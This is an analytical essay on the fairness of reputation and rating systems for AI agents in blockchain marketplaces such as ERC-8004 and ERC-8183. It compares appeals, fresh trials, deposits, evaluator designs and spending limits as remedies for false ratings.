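Aggregators and adjudicators should publish how often they reverse a rating. Landau and colleagues want government agencies to monitor how many decisions people challenge, since a high number may point to a flaw in the system. But there can be many errors even when the reversal rate is low, so somebody also has to check the ratings of parties that never complained.

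An auditor could place one test order with each of 100 randomly chosen suppliers that fall below an 85% threshold. If 85 of the orders arrive as promised, the excluded suppliers are on average about as reliable as buyers require, so the threshold must be turning away many good ones. One order per supplier is too few to identify the good ones, but the test would provide the missing evidence about the threshold at a modest price. Citron and Pasquale want regulators to be able to run this kind of test.

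### What ERC-8004 provides

ERC-8004 meets one of these requirements and parts of a few others.

| Requirement | ERC-8004 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proof of a dealing | Optional, and the registry doesn't check it |
| Notice | A public record of each new rating, but none of scores or refusals |
| Right of reply | Yes, but replies don't change the average |
| Limits during a dispute | None, and no way to mark a rating as disputed |
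| Independent adjudicator | None |
| Expiry | None |
| Corrections that reach every copy | A public record of each withdrawn rating, which copies can ignore |
| Published error rates | None, though outsiders can study the raw ratings |

Only the rater can withdraw a false rating under the draft on Ethereum's standards site, and according to Quicknode the same is true of the live contract. Even if a court found the rating malicious, the registry's average would still include it unless the rater withdrew it. A rater that has lost the key to its account can't do that.

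A buyer can exclude a false rating by leaving the rater off its list when it requests an average. But the registry's summary function can filter only by rater and tag, so this usually removes that rater's other ratings of the agent too. Aggregators that do their own calculations can drop a single rating, but each has to decide to do so.

Even a withdrawn rating can harm an agent. Quicknode's explorer, a website for looking up agents, leaves withdrawn ratings out of an agent's average but lowers its "reliability" score if there are many of them. An agent could therefore lose points for convincing customers that their ratings were wrong. A rival could presumably also post ratings and withdraw them to lower that score.

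Giving the rated agent the power to withdraw ratings would be worse, because the agent could remove every complaint. When early drafts still required agents to give clients permission to rate them, a developer in De Rossi and colleagues' forum thread suggested letting agents revoke that permission. An agent could then have blocked ratings from any client it expected to complain.

The planned Validation Registry might provide independent verdicts. In the draft, an agent's owner can ask a validator to check a job, and the validator can revise its answer later. But the owner chooses the validator, and a favourable verdict doesn't remove the rating. Buyers would have to agree on which validators to trust and give their verdicts more weight than the rater's.

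### The repairs that researchers propose

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to ERC-8004:

1. A standard test would show whether an agent is live, and placeholders would have no reputation.
2. Each tag would have a fixed unit and range.
3. The default score would be a median or an average without the extremes, and would limit each rater's influence. One rater on Base had left 1,181 ratings of the same agent.
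4. Each rating would refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too strict at first, the registry would count ratings with and without evidence separately.
5. Influence would cost more when more is at stake. For example, a rater might put down a deposit and lose it after a successful dispute, or ratings might count in proportion to the money paid.
6. A default filter would group raters who share a funder and cap each group's influence.

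These changes would make false ratings rarer and less influential, which matters more than any appeal if the ratings are mostly fake. Almost no ratings on today's registry have evidence, so requiring it would settle most disputes without a reviewer, but it would also remove nearly every score, including those of many working agents. Counting ratings with and without evidence separately seems a better way to start.

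The listed changes would help much less when a real customer gives an agent a false rating. They don't include notice of a low score, protection during a dispute or a way to correct copies. The fifth change depends on a "successful dispute", but Xiong and colleagues don't say who would decide whether a dispute succeeds. They also haven't built or tested the changes.

Deposits may also discourage honest complaints. Suppose a rater has to put down $10, sellers dispute half of all bad ratings, and the adjudicator gets one dispute in ten wrong. A false complaint then costs an average of $4.50, far more than it does today. But an honest complaint costs an average of 50 cents, and since it mainly helps other buyers, many customers wouldn't bother. A deposit of a few cents for a small job, with a larger one for ratings that could change a score a lot, would do less harm.

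### Evaluators in ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a newer draft standard, describes a contract that holds a client's money while an agent works. The client names an evaluator when it creates the job. After the agent submits its work, the evaluator either approves it, which pays the agent, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client can get its money back even if the agent has delivered.

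This would improve the evidence behind ratings, since each rating could refer to a funded job. It also stops a client from taking its money back once the agent has submitted its work. The agent can see who the evaluator is and turn down the job if it doesn't trust them.

The client can name itself as evaluator. It then gains by rejecting good work, because it gets its money back and may be able to keep the work. An outside evaluator may be biased toward approval, because the sample code can pay it a fee for approving work but not for rejecting it. Paying the same fee for either decision would remove this bias.

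The evaluator doesn't have to give a reason, and the draft rules out appeals: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." Crapis and colleagues also recommend turning job outcomes into ERC-8004 reputation signals, and suggest that clients could automatically block agents below a reputation threshold. One mistaken rejection could therefore cost an agent its pay, lower its score and bar it from the next job, without anyone reviewing the case.

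Clients could fix much of this without changing the draft standard, because the evaluator can be a program. That program could collect votes from three independent reviewers, or wait a day for objections before approving or rejecting the work. The add-on that writes ratings to ERC-8004 could also wait until the dispute period ended. The draft allows these safeguards but does not require them, and an agent that badly needs work may accept a job without them.

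### Appeals compared with second chances

We can use the model with three trial jobs and a Beta score threshold of 0.7 to see which remedy would help the most good agents. We compare agents that do 90% of their jobs well with agents that do only half of them well.

In a fresh trial, buyers ignore the old record once and treat the agent as a newcomer. The table compares fresh trials with appeals, counting exclusions by the fourth job. It assumes that a successful appeal permanently reinstates a good agent and that reviewers never reinstate a bad one.

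| Remedy | 90% agents shut out | 50% agents that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 6.3% |
| One in five excluded agents appeals, and half of them win | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| All excluded agents appeal, and half of them win | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| One fresh trial for every excluded agent | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Two fresh trials for every excluded agent | 4.1% | 17.6% |

The fresh trial helps far more good agents than an appeal does, mainly because nobody has to notice the exclusion, gather evidence or convince a reviewer. The figures also overstate how much appeals help. An appeal can correct a false rating, but if a good agent was excluded because it failed a job through bad luck, the rating is accurate and a careful reviewer would leave it alone.

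The two remedies work best together. If biased ratings cut the 90% agent's recorded success rate to 85%, perfect appeals would lower its chance of exclusion from 47.8% to 34.4%, a fresh trial would lower it to 22.8%, and both together would lower it to 11.8%. A fresh trial alone does not help against a rival who posts false complaints every time the agent returns, so someone must be able to remove the complaints.

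Whether fresh trials are worth the extra bad agents depends on how many applicants are reliable. If 800 of 1,000 agents are 90% reliable and the rest 50%, one fresh trial each brings back about 181 good agents and lets in 12 more bad ones. If only 200 are 90% reliable, it brings back 45 good agents and lets in 47 bad ones. Most of the bad agents would be removed after later failures, but they would spoil more orders first. Today's registries are probably closer to the case with mostly bad agents, since only 3–15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, have a valid file and list a service.

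On a registry with free registration, a bad agent can already get a fresh trial by registering under a new name. Offering a fresh trial to agents that keep their names would mostly help those that cannot or will not hide their past.

### Should buyers have to deal with anyone?

Most of these requirements fall on the registries and aggregators that supply the scores, rather than on buyers, who may object that they should be free to avoid a supplier they distrust for any lawful reason. A small company that remembers a bad delivery shouldn't have to hold a hearing before it tries another supplier. American credit law already divides duties similarly, in that a lender can refuse a loan but the credit bureau has to correct a false report.

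The objection is weaker when one score decides most of a supplier's business. The supplier then has few alternatives, which is one of Stewart's reasons for putting such duties on private companies. Stewart also argues that companies benefit when challenges expose faults in their systems. For example, buyers would regain good suppliers that a faulty score had hidden.

Fresh trials require buyers to place orders. Pallais's hiring experiment suggests that individual buyers won't offer enough trials, because most of the benefit goes to the worker. A marketplace could pay for trials from its fees and let buyers volunteer to take part.

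### What if agents dispute everything?

An AI agent can write a thousand disputes as easily as one. Landau and colleagues recommend research into what they call "out-of-control" contestability, in which bots flood a process meant for people. A cheat could also benefit from a flood, because honest sellers' disputes would wait in the same queue.

A refundable deposit can deter junk disputes if the adjudicator is fairly accurate. Suppose filing a dispute requires a $5 deposit, which the filer forfeits if they lose. A seller with a 90% chance of winning expects to lose 50 cents, while someone filing junk with a 2% chance expects to lose $4.90. People who can't spare $5 would need a waiver. The adjudicator could also decide identical disputes together, so that ten complaints about the same misread delivery date need only one review.

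Most small disputes should never reach a reviewer. Software can reject a rating that has no valid payment behind it, or correct one given on the wrong scale, at almost no cost. For a job worth 70 cents, an automatic check and a fresh trial later may be the only process that is justified.

### Could limits in advance replace reputation?

Some researchers would prefer to set limits in advance on what agents can do and monitor them while they work, partly because an agent's model can change while its name stays the same. *AgentValve* comes close to this by replacing a global score with limits on payments. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to other agents. A payment goes through only if enough trust links the buyer to the seller.

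Suppose a buyer pays a translator $5 through a middleman they both deal with. *AgentValve* sets aside $5 of the buyer's trust in the middleman and $5 of the middleman's trust in the translator. After a good rating, it releases both amounts and creates $5 of direct trust between the buyer and the translator. After a bad rating, both amounts disappear permanently. If the buyer gives no rating in time, the system releases both amounts and treats the result as neutral.

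This limits the damage from a false complaint, because the translator keeps its links to everyone else. It also makes false complaints expensive. If no chain has more than four links, an attacker that has paid honest agents $100 can destroy at most $300 of trust between honest agents. But a mistaken complaint permanently removes trust, including trust in the middleman, who did nothing wrong. Approving a typical payment costs about 4–21 cents in the prototype, which is a lot for a job worth less than a dollar.

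Checking agents in advance can also replace some of what reputation does. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) sets out a standard way for outside services to check an ERC-8004 agent's contract code, website and wallet, among other things. These checks might catch an unsafe agent before it has any customers, but they can't show a buyer whether its translations are good.

Limits and checks work well alongside reputation because they reduce what a buyer can lose. A buyer that risks only $5 can afford to try a supplier with a disputed rating, which gives the supplier a chance to earn a new one. But checks can be wrong too. If an outside service mistakenly flags an honest agent's wallet, buyers may refuse the agent before it has any ratings. That agent would need the same notice and independent review as one with a false score.
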